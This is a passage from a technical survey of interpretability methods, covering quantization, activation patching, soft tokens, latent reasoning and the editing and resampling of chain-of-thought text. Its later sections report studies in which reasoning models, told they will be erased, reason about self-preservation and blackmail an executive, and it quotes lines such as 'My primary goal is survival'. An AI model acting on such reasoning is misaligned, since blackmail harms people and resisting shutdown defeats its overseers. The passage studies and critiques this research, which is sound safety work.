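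Restoring the top 30 heads recovered 71% of the lost log-probability in Qwen3-4B (1,152 heads), 74% in Llama-3.2-3B (672 heads) and 59% in Qwen3-1.7B (448 heads). A crude gradient was therefore enough to find a small group of heads responsible for most of the loss. But restoring a single head rarely helped. Of the 12 highest-ranked heads in each model, none helped alone in Qwen3-4B, one did in Llama-3.2-3B and two did in Qwen3-1.7B. Restoring the signal from one head to another never helped in more than 120 attempts per model.

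Patching one component at a time would therefore suggest that the heads are irrelevant to retrieval. The earlier example of two components that cross a rounding boundary only together shows the same pattern, but these experiments don't establish that rounding boundaries are the cause here. For induction, by contrast, 7, 10 and 11 of the 12 heads helped individually.

They also tested whether retrieval fails because rounding error in a head's attention scores exceeds the margin between the correct key and its strongest competitor. In Qwen3-4B, this explanation predicted failure on 1% of the prompts that the full-precision model answers correctly, but the actual rate was 37%. A statistical model based on the same margins explained almost none of the variation between prompts.

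Restoring full-precision values can also overshoot. In a six-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B without rotation, restoring the top 30 heads recovered 178% of the loss, so the patched model did better on this measure than the original. The patched model combines full-precision heads with a network that rounds everything else, which neither model does in normal use.

A successful repair needs a control in which the same change is applied to the original model. Amplifying the outputs of the retrieval heads raised the accuracy of the rotated four-bit Qwen3-4B from 42.0% to 54.1%, above the original model's 51.9%. But the same change raised the original model's accuracy to 60.9%. Amplification improves retrieval in general, so its success does not show that rounding had weakened those heads' outputs.

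### Compensation by the rest of the network

A quantized model can also give nearly the same output as the original after losing much of the mechanism that produced it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* on the names task, where the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Retrieval heads raise the logit of the right name, while copy-suppression heads counteract them by lowering the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict.

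Let D be the direct contribution to the logit difference that the damaged heads lose, and let H be the fall in the final logit difference. Then

H = D − R − B − N,

where R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization. The equation separates the direct effect of the damage from its total effect, and identifies which parts of the network make up the difference.

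In one experiment, rounding the weights of the top ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to four bits reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the output by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up 68% of the loss. The calibration was deliberately poor, with the grid stretched to three times its normal range on one side. The result therefore demonstrates compensation but does not show how much damage a good four-bit quantizer would do.

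In a separate comparison across model sizes, Gupta and colleagues chose each step size to minimize the error in the weights. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. They aimed for a loss of about 0.5 logits in every model, but two of the mid-sized Pythia models never reached it at four bits.

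To explain the difference, they zero-ablated retrieval heads until each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. The table gives the results in logits for the smallest and largest models.

| Quantity | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Recovered through weaker copy suppression | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Recovered by other attention heads | 0.17 | 0.07 |
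| Recovered by MLP layers | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Effect of final normalization | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Fall in the output | −0.07 | 0.58 |

In the small model, the output even rose slightly. Most of the compensation came from copy suppression, which normally removes about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one. When the retrieval heads stop promoting a name, the suppression of that name also weakens, and this compensates more in the small model because its suppression is normally stronger.

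The large model still responds to the damage. Holding selected backup heads at their original outputs increased the fall in Pythia-12B's output from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. This increase is much larger than the 0.07 logits the other attention heads recovered in total. One possible explanation, left to future work, is that many heads respond in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel out.

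These results all come from one task with simple templates. The copy-suppression heads also stayed in full precision, so quantizing a whole model could weaken the compensation.

### When a full-precision explanation applies

The evidence for reusing an explanation from the original model is strongest for rounded weights and broad claims, such as which layers and token positions a model relies on. Patching and ablation results for Llama-3.1-8B support reuse at four bits with GPTQ but not at two bits, although Zhou and colleagues stress that the number of bits does not itself determine whether the mechanism collapses. To test another quantized model, a researcher can copy an early activation from the original into it. If this does not restore the right answer, the original's explanation no longer applies.

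Claims about individual features need a separate check, even at six or seven bits. Duan found that a feature's highest activation in the original model is the best single predictor of whether it survives quantization. At 6 bits, 96% of the features in the top quarter by this measure survived in Pythia-70M and 92% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 13% and 5% in the bottom quarter. A safety monitor that depends on a feature with a low peak activation is therefore a poor candidate for transfer to the quantized model. Running both models on the same text and correlating the feature's activations would reveal the problem, though a high correlation would not prove that the feature still has the same effect.

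The check should use the prompts that the explanation is about. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared four models on the same factual questions. When activations were rounded to four bits, each model lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that only it had given. Of the correct answers that all four had given, three models lost only 6% to 9%, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%. An explanation of how a model recalls an obscure fact is therefore much more likely to fail than one for a well-known fact, and an average such as perplexity would barely show the difference.

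If the deployed model rounds its activations, gradients from the original model describe a smooth function that the deployed model does not compute. These gradients can still suggest candidates, but exact patches of both single components and groups in the quantized model have to confirm them. Both runs should use the same hardware, because Sathyanarayanan and Xu saw results for individual prompts with the block rotation of Qwen3-4B differ by up to 9 nats between GPUs, a factor of about 8,000 in probability.

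An explanation that attributes behavior to particular components needs a measurement of those components as well as the output. In the Pythia-410M experiment, measuring the direct contribution of the ten retrieval heads in the quantized model revealed a loss three times as large as the output showed. The output alone would suggest that the heads still made most of their original contribution. The test has to use the model in question, because a smaller model from the same family may compensate for damage that affects the larger model's output.

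## Gradients and activation patches across sampled tokens

At each step of text generation, sampling keeps a single token and discards most of the information in the last layer's vector, far more than rounding to any four-bit format would. A researcher who edits an activation at one step therefore needs to know how the edit can affect later steps.

### The token channel and the cache channel

An edit can affect later steps by changing which token is sampled. It can also affect them through the key-value cache, which stores each layer's keys and values from earlier positions so that later positions can attend to them. An edit in one layer changes the keys and values stored for the layers above it, so it can affect later steps even if the sampled tokens stay the same.

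If the model always writes the most likely token (greedy decoding), an edit has no effect through the token channel unless it closes the gap between the two highest logits. The cache channel has no such threshold, so even a very small edit passes through it.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, isolated the effect an edit has through the cache in Qwen3-4B. They asked the model for an integer from 1 to 30 and added 1.8 to one MLP neuron at the last position before the answer, which changed the answer from 17 to 15. The model wrote "1" first in both runs, and the edit was no longer active when the model processed that digit, so only the cache could carry the difference. After the "1", the logit of "7" minus the logit of "5" was 0.39 without the edit and −0.03 with it.

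They then copied stored keys and values between the runs. Copying those of just two layers, 32 and 33, moved the difference by about 0.29 in either direction. Copying from the unedited run into the edited one restored the answer 17. Copying in the opposite direction left the answer at 17, because the unedited run was further from a tie. Counting changed answers would therefore suggest that these layers matter in only one direction.

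Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 18 on which a tested edit changed the most likely answer. Its two leading candidates were almost tied, while the typical gap between 17 and 15 was about 50 times as large. On another prompt, the same neuron influenced the second digit, but the answer remained 17.

The cache can also carry whole behaviors. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, finetuned three models on 12 tasks and had each original model write its answer using the finetuned model's cache for the same prompt. Habits such as answering in German mostly transferred, but skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not. This suggests the skills depend on the finetuned weights while the model is generating the answer. Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the formatting tokens that are identical in every training example.

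Patches that do not change the cache can miss such effects. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that patching the residual stream at every layer did not repair a divergence caused by 16-bit rounding. It proposes that the errors remain in the stored keys and values, which the patch does not change.

### How often a small change flips a token

Rounding errors are a natural test of the token channel because they disturb activations slightly without any intended effect. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) ran three models on the same inputs with different batch sizes, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. In the common bfloat16 format, this typically moved activations by up to about 1%. The first generated token changed in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token, 25% of paired runs differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed.

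Khatri also applied probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, to both runs. During generation, a probe's classification changed in 0.12% to 0.15% of cases when the runs' tokens matched, and in 12.9% when they had diverged. A disturbance of this size therefore has little effect on the probes through the cache, but a large effect once it changes a token.

Small numerical differences change the chosen token mainly where the top two logits are nearly tied. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on 100 mathematics problems with a small Llama model, and the outputs diverged on 59. Where they diverged, the gap between the top two logits was typically about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matched points where the outputs agreed. Near-ties are common enough that a long text usually contains one. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026)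 found that a single rounding step in a logit could change the top token at 5.6% to 10.8% of positions, depending on the task. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), more than 90% of a reasoning model's greedy answers diverged somewhere under bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit arithmetic.

If the text changes after an activation edit, that is weak evidence that the edit did anything specific, because a random edit of the same size may also change the text. Such a random edit is therefore a useful control.

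### The gradient of an average over texts

Backpropagation stops at the sampling step, because a token's number has no derivative. The average outcome over many samples, however, can vary smoothly with an activation. Let a be the activation, y the text that the model writes, p(y | a) its probability, and F(y, a) a score, such as whether the answer is correct. The gradient of the average score is

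∇E[F] = E[F(y, a) · ∇ log p(y | a)] + E[∇F(y, a)],

where both gradients on the right are with respect to a, with the text held fixed. The first term is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE. It requires only the gradient of the text's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so nothing has to be differentiated through a draw. The second term is the ordinary gradient on a fixed text. If the score depends only on what the model wrote, the second term is zero and the entire effect is in the first.

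The estimator is unbiased, but its variance grows with the length of the text. Suppose raising a by a small amount raises the log-odds of one token by the same amount. The token has a probability of 0.5, and the answer is correct if the model writes it and wrong otherwise. The true derivative of accuracy with respect to a is 0.25. Each rollout (one sampled continuation) gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0, so 100 rollouts estimate the derivative with a standard error of 0.025.

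Now suppose that a has the same influence on 399 other tokens that do not affect the answer. The derivative is still 0.25, but the estimate from each correct rollout now includes 399 random terms of +0.5 or −0.5, so the same precision takes about 80,000 rollouts. Subtracting the average score from F keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces the number of rollouts to about 40,000.

To measure the effect of an edit of a specific size, it is usually simpler to sample texts with and without the edit and compare the outcomes. With 1,000 texts in each set, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 50% is 2.2 percentage points. Using the same random draws for both sets can reduce this error.

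### Mixtures of tokens

Another way around sampling is to skip it. Instead of drawing a token, the model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

e = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ.

This mixture is called a soft token. It varies smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass through it, but they are biased because the response to the averaged embedding differs from the average of the responses to each token. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings −1 and 1 and the score is F(e) = e². The score is 1 for either token, so changing their probabilities does not change the expected score. With a soft token, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the second token. At p = 0.7, its derivative with respect to p is 1.6 instead of the correct value of 0.

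Supporters of soft tokens hoped that a mixture would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three reasoning models that had not been trained with mixtures. The table shows the models' average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Greedy tokens | Sampled tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
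| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 |

Soft tokens did worse than sampling in all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a soft token, its most likely token alone, or its second most likely token alone. The next-token predictions from the soft token were nearly identical to those from the top token and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second.

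They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it makes most likely. With a mixture of 60% of one token and 40% of another, both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, and the 60% token's continuation dominated in later layers.

The network therefore turns the mixture back into something close to a discrete choice. Unless the top tokens have nearly equal weights in the mixture, a small change in those weights should have little effect on the next prediction, so the gradient through a soft token may be nearly as uninformative as the gradient through a sampled one.

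Wu and colleagues obtained better results by adding randomness with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which uses the weights

wᵢ ∝ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ),

where each gᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The token with the largest weight is then an exact sample from the original probabilities. Lowering the temperature τ brings the mixture closer to a single token, which reduces the bias but makes the gradients more variable. This version outperformed both plain soft tokens and ordinary written reasoning, although better answers do not show that gradients through the mixture are accurate.

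### Fixed text and free continuation

A researcher can replay a text with an edited activation and measure how the probabilities of its tokens change. Because the text is fixed, the edit can affect later positions only through the cache. Replaying takes little compute and has no sampling noise, but the edited model might never have generated that text. If the model instead samples new tokens after the edit, the result is the edit's total effect, through both the cache and the sampled tokens.

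The two measurements can disagree almost completely. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a direction to make safe responses more likely and unsafe ones less likely. They added it in one layer, only at the third token of the chain of thought. On 273 harmful requests, this raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's share of safe responses from 29% to 82%.

The unedited model nearly always begins with "Okay, so I". The edit changed "I" to "the" in 94% of 272 responses checked. To separate the effect of the changed token from that of the edited activation, Zhang and colleagues either inserted the changed token without editing the activation, or edited the activation but forced the original token. The model then continued freely. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of safe responses on two sets of harmful requests.

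| Condition | 273 requests | 450 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Activation edited, next token free | +50.7 | +27.3 |
| Only the next token changed | +49.6 | +26.8 |
| Activation edited, original next token forced | −0.2 | +0.7 |

About 98% of the gain came through a single token. When Zhang and colleagues replayed fixed texts, the edit's effect on the predictions faded quickly after the first few tokens. Judging by the replays alone, the edit would have seemed to hardly matter to the rest of the response.

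The edit's effect also depended on its token position. With the same direction and size, the gain on the 273 requests was 27 to 55 points at the second to sixth tokens, but only 8 to 12 points at the seventh to ninth. Between the third and fifth tokens, the gain fell from 49 to 27 points, even though probes got better at predicting an unsafe response, rising from 0.71 to 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A position where a probe predicts a property well is therefore not necessarily a good place to change it.

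Zhang and colleagues separated the channels at only one position in one model, and that model's opening words hardly vary. Qwen3-8B was already safe about 80% of the time, and the best single edit raised that by 6 points. The whole effect passed through the cache in Huang and Liu's example, but almost none of it did in Zhang and colleagues' test, so neither result shows which channel usually matters more.

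### Single tokens that redirect an answer

The effect of an edit through one token depends on how much it changes the token's probability and on how much the token matters. Let p(w) and p′(w) be the probabilities of token w before and after the edit, and let v(w) be the average score when the model writes w and continues freely. The effect through this token is

Σ_w [p′(w) − p(w)] · v(w).

If two tokens lead to equally good answers, moving probability from one to the other has no effect on the score.

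Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, estimated how the final answer depends on each token in GPT-3.5's responses. At every position, they inserted each alternative token whose probability was at least 5% (up to ten) and sampled 30 continuations of each. A second model extracted the final answers.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. When it wrote "Mia" at that point, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Writing "Robin" would have led to a completely different set of answers. Tokens that look trivial can also change the likely answer. In a word problem about weekly electricity use, the most likely answer, wrong in both cases, was $3,528 after an opening parenthesis and $504 after "by" in the same place.

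Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to find abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers along each text. They also estimated a survival rate, the chance of sampling every token of the text without drawing an alternative token that greatly changes this distribution. They analyzed about 30 examples per task.

| Task | Texts with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
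| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories | 7% | 27% |

Many small risks can produce a low survival rate without any single decisive token. For example, a 1% risk at each of 150 tokens leaves a survival rate of 22%. The estimates may also be noisy because Bigelow and colleagues weight each continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. A few of the 30 continuations can therefore dominate the result. The method uses about a million tokens per question, which is one reason to resample whole sentences instead.

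Looking for positions where the next token is uncertain, as measured by entropy, takes less compute. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of tokens in chains of thought have high entropy and called them forks. But entropy does not measure v(w). *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model uncertain between "company" and "company's", a choice that hardly changes the reasoning. The paper uses entropy only to select candidates, then substitutes tokens and samples continuations. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function.

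Entropy is more useful for predicting how easily an edit can change the next token. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that models are easier to steer through their activations at tokens where the models are more uncertain. We would expect this from the margin.

Activation edits show that a language model's activations contain some information about words several tokens ahead. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering activations at the end of a couplet's first line changed the rhyme at the end of the second. Steering a model toward an answer that begins with a consonant also made it write "a" instead of "an" more often before the answer. These results complicate the suggestion by Bigelow and colleagues that unexpected forks may mean models choose what to say as they go, without a plan, though a single sampled token can still override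 the information in the activations.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some models don't sample tokens while reasoning. In Coconut, the last layer's vector at one step becomes the input to the next, and the model returns to ordinary text only for its answer. CODI works almost the same way but first passes the vector through a small trained network. Unlike Discrete Latent Reasoning, neither model rounds these vectors to a fixed list of codes. A small edit to one vector can affect every later step, and gradients can pass from the probability of the first answer token back through the whole chain.

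*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small versions of both systems, with six latent vectors per question. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained to write out their reasoning or to answer immediately.

| Task | Written reasoning | No reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 41.6 | 16.8 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
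| Logic (PrOntoQA) | 99.3 | 87.9 | 99.0 | 95.1 |
| Logic with more search (ProsQA) | 74.2 | 76.0 | 98.0 | 81.6 |

The first experiment ended the reasoning early to test whether the models need their latent vectors. On one mathematics problem, a model answered 85 after zero or one vector, 55 (the correct answer) after two, 165 after three, and 55 again after four or more. On the logic tasks, the models often gave the same answer with no latent vectors. Coconut's large advantage on ProsQA may therefore come mainly from how it was trained rather than from reasoning in vectors when answering.

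Where the vectors were necessary, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to look for the steps of a known solution. For a problem solved by 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, they found 30, 40 and 70 among the top tokens at different vectors. They recovered a complete solution for 71% to 93% of correct answers, but for only 24% to 36% of incorrect ones.

Numbers given in the question count as available in these rates, so a match does not require the vectors to contain them. Many problems also had several accepted solutions, with a median of five, which gives more chances of a match. The method works least well on wrong answers, where an explanation would often be most useful, because researchers must know in advance which steps to look for.

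Finding a number in a vector does not show that the answer depends on it, but activation patching can test this directly. In CALR, replacing one block of latent vectors usually changed the answer as predicted if the model regenerated the later blocks, but almost never if they stayed fixed. Whether later steps are regenerated or held fixed therefore matters even when the model never samples a token between steps.

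## Editing and resampling chain-of-thought text

In an ordinary reasoning model, the text written so far determines the contents of the cache, and therefore the probabilities of what the model writes next. A researcher can therefore change the reasoning by editing this text, without using a gradient or inserting a value that lies between two states. But the new text may be something the model would never have written, and the model can later write text that undoes the change.

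### Truncating and corrupting the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) applied ablation to text. The experiments cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after truncation or an added mistake, the reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning the answer was already determined before the model wrote the reasoning. The results varied widely between tasks. Answers depended most on the reasoning in AQuA (algebra) and LogiQA (logic), perhaps because the model was poor at these tasks without it.

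*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simple version of the filler test. It replaces the whole chain of thought with "..." and counts the original chain as faithful if the answer changes. The test has the same weakness as zero ablation, since the answer may change only because "..." is an unusual replacement for reasoning.

Reasoning models often recover when their chain of thought is damaged. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that all nine of their models could solve and changed one step in each model's own reasoning. The changes included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false fact and a wrong step. When the models continued from there, most nearly always reached the right answer.

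The models expressed more doubt right after an edit. The share of sentences expressing doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", rose from its normal level of about 15% and returned to it within about five sentences. QwQ-32B's reasoning also became 167% longer when the edit was a Wikipedia paragraph and 16% longer when it was a wrong step. These reactions would not show up in a test that records only the final answer.

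Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. It was the largest edit because it rewrote all the reasoning up to the chosen point. It also removed expressions of doubt, leaving them in only 7% of sentences. The models continued in the same confident style, and for seven of the nine, the reasoning they wrote was 22% to 62% shorter than the original.

### Resampling from each sentence

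Truncating the reasoning and forcing an immediate answer can also miss sentences that matter. Suppose the model always calculates a necessary number near the end of its reasoning. Forced answers will be wrong at every earlier point, even right after the sentence that led the model to calculate the number.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model finish. They divide the reasoning into sentences S₁, S₂, and so on. For each sentence Sᵢ, they sample 100 rollouts that start just after it and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. They keep the replacements that differ in meaning from the original, written Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ, and compare the final answers:

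importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)].

Here A is the final answer with the original sentence, A′ is the answer with a replacement, and D_KL is the KL divergence. If 80% of rollouts are correct with the original sentence and 40% with a replacement, the importance is 0.38. A separate model converts sentences to vectors, and two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below the median for all pairs in the dataset.

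They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 10 mathematics problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and so starts with a zero. In its 13th sentence, the model turns to a different approach, which eventually reveals the error. Most alternative sentences at that point lead to a wrong answer.

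Across the dataset, sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty had the highest importance. Measuring importance by forcing an immediate answer instead gave calculations the highest scores. Both results can be correct, because a calculation may supply the answer after an earlier plan has made that calculation inevitable.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) points out weaknesses in the formula. KL divergence has no sign, so it does not show whether a sentence moved the model toward or away from an answer, and it increases even when probability moves between irrelevant wrong answers. The similarity filter leaves few samples when the model nearly always writes the same thing. If only 5 of 100 replacements differ in meaning, an accuracy estimate near 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

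They instead measure a step's advantage, which is how much it raises the probability of the trace's final answer compared with the model's average continuation. They use 50 rollouts per step and count a step as consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this standard in a small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, expressions of uncertainty and calculations were among the steps most often consequential in correct answers. The finding about uncertainty agrees with *Thought Anchors*, but the finding about calculations does not.

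The text of a step is a poor guide to its advantage. In one geometry solution, two steps both begin by suggesting that the model may have made an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. A step with zero advantage can still be necessary. If the model would calculate the same intermediate value in every rollout, the step that writes it down has zero advantage, even if the answer would be wrong without that value.

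### Suppressing attention to a sentence

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its influence through the text that follows it. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues keep the original text and block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. They then measure how much the predicted probabilities change at each later token. This ablates the cache and could put the model in an unfamiliar state.

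Bogdan and colleagues checked the result against resampling, which can also estimate how much one sentence raises the chance of a particular later sentence. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should be more important. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the measures capture different effects and resampling is noisy. These correlations are evidence that the two methods detect something in common, but are too weak for one method to replace the other.

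Later work suggests caution about using the scores to infer how the steps of the written argument depend on each other. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeats the analysis on two 32-billion-parameter models and uses the scores to predict annotated links between reasoning steps. The scores did no better than linking each step to the most recent ones. A manual check of 30 high-scoring links missing from the annotations suggested that annotation errors did not explain the disagreement, so a model's computation may depend on a step that its written argument does not use. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that the method measures changes in all the predictions at a sentence's position rather than the effect on the sentence the model wrote. The method also blocks one sentence at a time, so it can miss the influence of a fact that two sentences both state.

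### Removed content that returns

A model can also restore a removed idea by writing it again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in their measurements in *Thought Branches*. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI system reads company emails showing that an executive named Kyle plans to erase it that afternoon and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

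Their resilience score counts how many times they must intervene before an idea stays out of the trace. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they add one to the score and resample from the matching sentence, repeating this until no close match appears. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores in all four models, at about 1 to 4.

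Resilience depends on the threshold for a close match, which is the median similarity. The search takes the best match from all the new sentences, so a longer continuation is more likely to contain a match above the threshold by chance. Sentences with common content, such as summaries of the emails, may look resilient partly for this reason.

Their second measure changes the importance formula so that the content must stay absent from the rest of the trace:

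importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

The original formula gave similar scores to all types of sentence in this scenario. Under the stricter formula, plans scored higher relative to other types than they had before, and self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, those scores correspond to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Comparing two samples of 100 rollouts from the same distribution would give a score of about 0.01 on average by chance, so scores this low are not evidence of an effect.

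The stricter formula introduces selection bias because it chooses rollouts based on everything the model writes afterward. A trace that never again mentions a plan to threaten Kyle can hardly end in blackmail, so plans should score high almost by definition. The same bias would probably exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements, since a model that never mentions its survival may be less inclined to blackmail anyone. The near-zero score for self-preservation statements is therefore more convincing than the high score for plans.

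This does not rule out self-preservation as a motive. Every rollout includes the prompt's instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes.

### Inserted and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested whether a new sentence can steer a model away from blackmail. They inserted sentences that express doubt, raise ethical concerns, suggest alternatives, question the plan, consider consequences or call for a pause. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible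 next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

The immediate effect on the reasoning differed much less. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 after it, and classified whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table gives the percentages for ignoring the sentence and for changing the plan, including those from a parallel test on mathematics problems.

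| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
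| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only 2.7 percentage points more often than handwritten ones, which is too small a gap to explain the large difference in final outcomes. The changes after off-policy sentences may have been temporary, but a 128-character window is too short to show this. The table also has no figures for unedited reasoning, so some of the changes might have happened without any edit.

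Resampling does not show the same advantage in mathematics. Handwritten sentences changed the plan most often there, and the model ignored resampled sentences most often. On a separate scale from 0 to 5, resampled sentences had the largest average local effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Their results therefore support preferring resampling in decision-making scenarios, but they do not show that models generally ignore off-policy text.

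### Selecting sentences by their meaning

After a fixed prefix (the prompt and all the reasoning so far), a sampled sentence and the same tokens inserted by a researcher lead to the same probabilities for later text, because the model has no memory apart from the text. Choosing sampled sentences for their meaning therefore cannot also select moments when the model was already about to change course, though it might when the prefix varies. With the prefix fixed, a resampled sentence can have a larger effect than a handwritten one only because its words are different. For example, the sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere.

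Averaging over different prefixes can make a sentence seem to have an effect that it doesn't have. Suppose that expressing doubt has no effect on whether the model blackmails. At half of the positions, the model blackmails in 90% of samples and expresses doubt in 2%. At the other half, the figures are 40% and 30%. The overall blackmail rate is 65%, but among samples with doubt it is 43%, so doubt seems to reduce blackmail by 22 percentage points. Inserting a handwritten sentence of doubt at every position would correctly show no effect.

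Comparing each position with its own baseline removes this bias. Macar and colleagues intervened at five positions in each trace and report changes in the rate of blackmail, which should remove at least part of the bias. However, a resampled sentence is available only where the model sometimes writes one with the intended meaning, and doubt may have its greatest effect at those positions. A fairer test would insert handwritten and resampled sentences at the same positions and weight every position equally.

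The similarity filter can also let in sentences with a different meaning. For example, the "consequences" group includes the resampled sentence "Is there an action required for that?", which in context is about whether a news email needs a reply. A stricter filter would remove such cases but leave fewer positions with any candidates.

Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences, but these were less effective than resampled ones. They conclude that matching the model's overall distribution matters more than the probability of individual tokens. The result also fits the simpler explanation that resampled sentences respond more specifically to the preceding text.

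### Whether models notice inserted text

In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction because the model treats it as "not me" or "not relevant". Two 2026 studies tested whether models can recognize such text.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the reasoning of four open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2. The models detected changes no better than chance unless the prompt warned them that their reasoning might have been altered. With a warning, they usually did only modestly better than chance, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, so they apparently look for anything unusual rather than recognize their own style.

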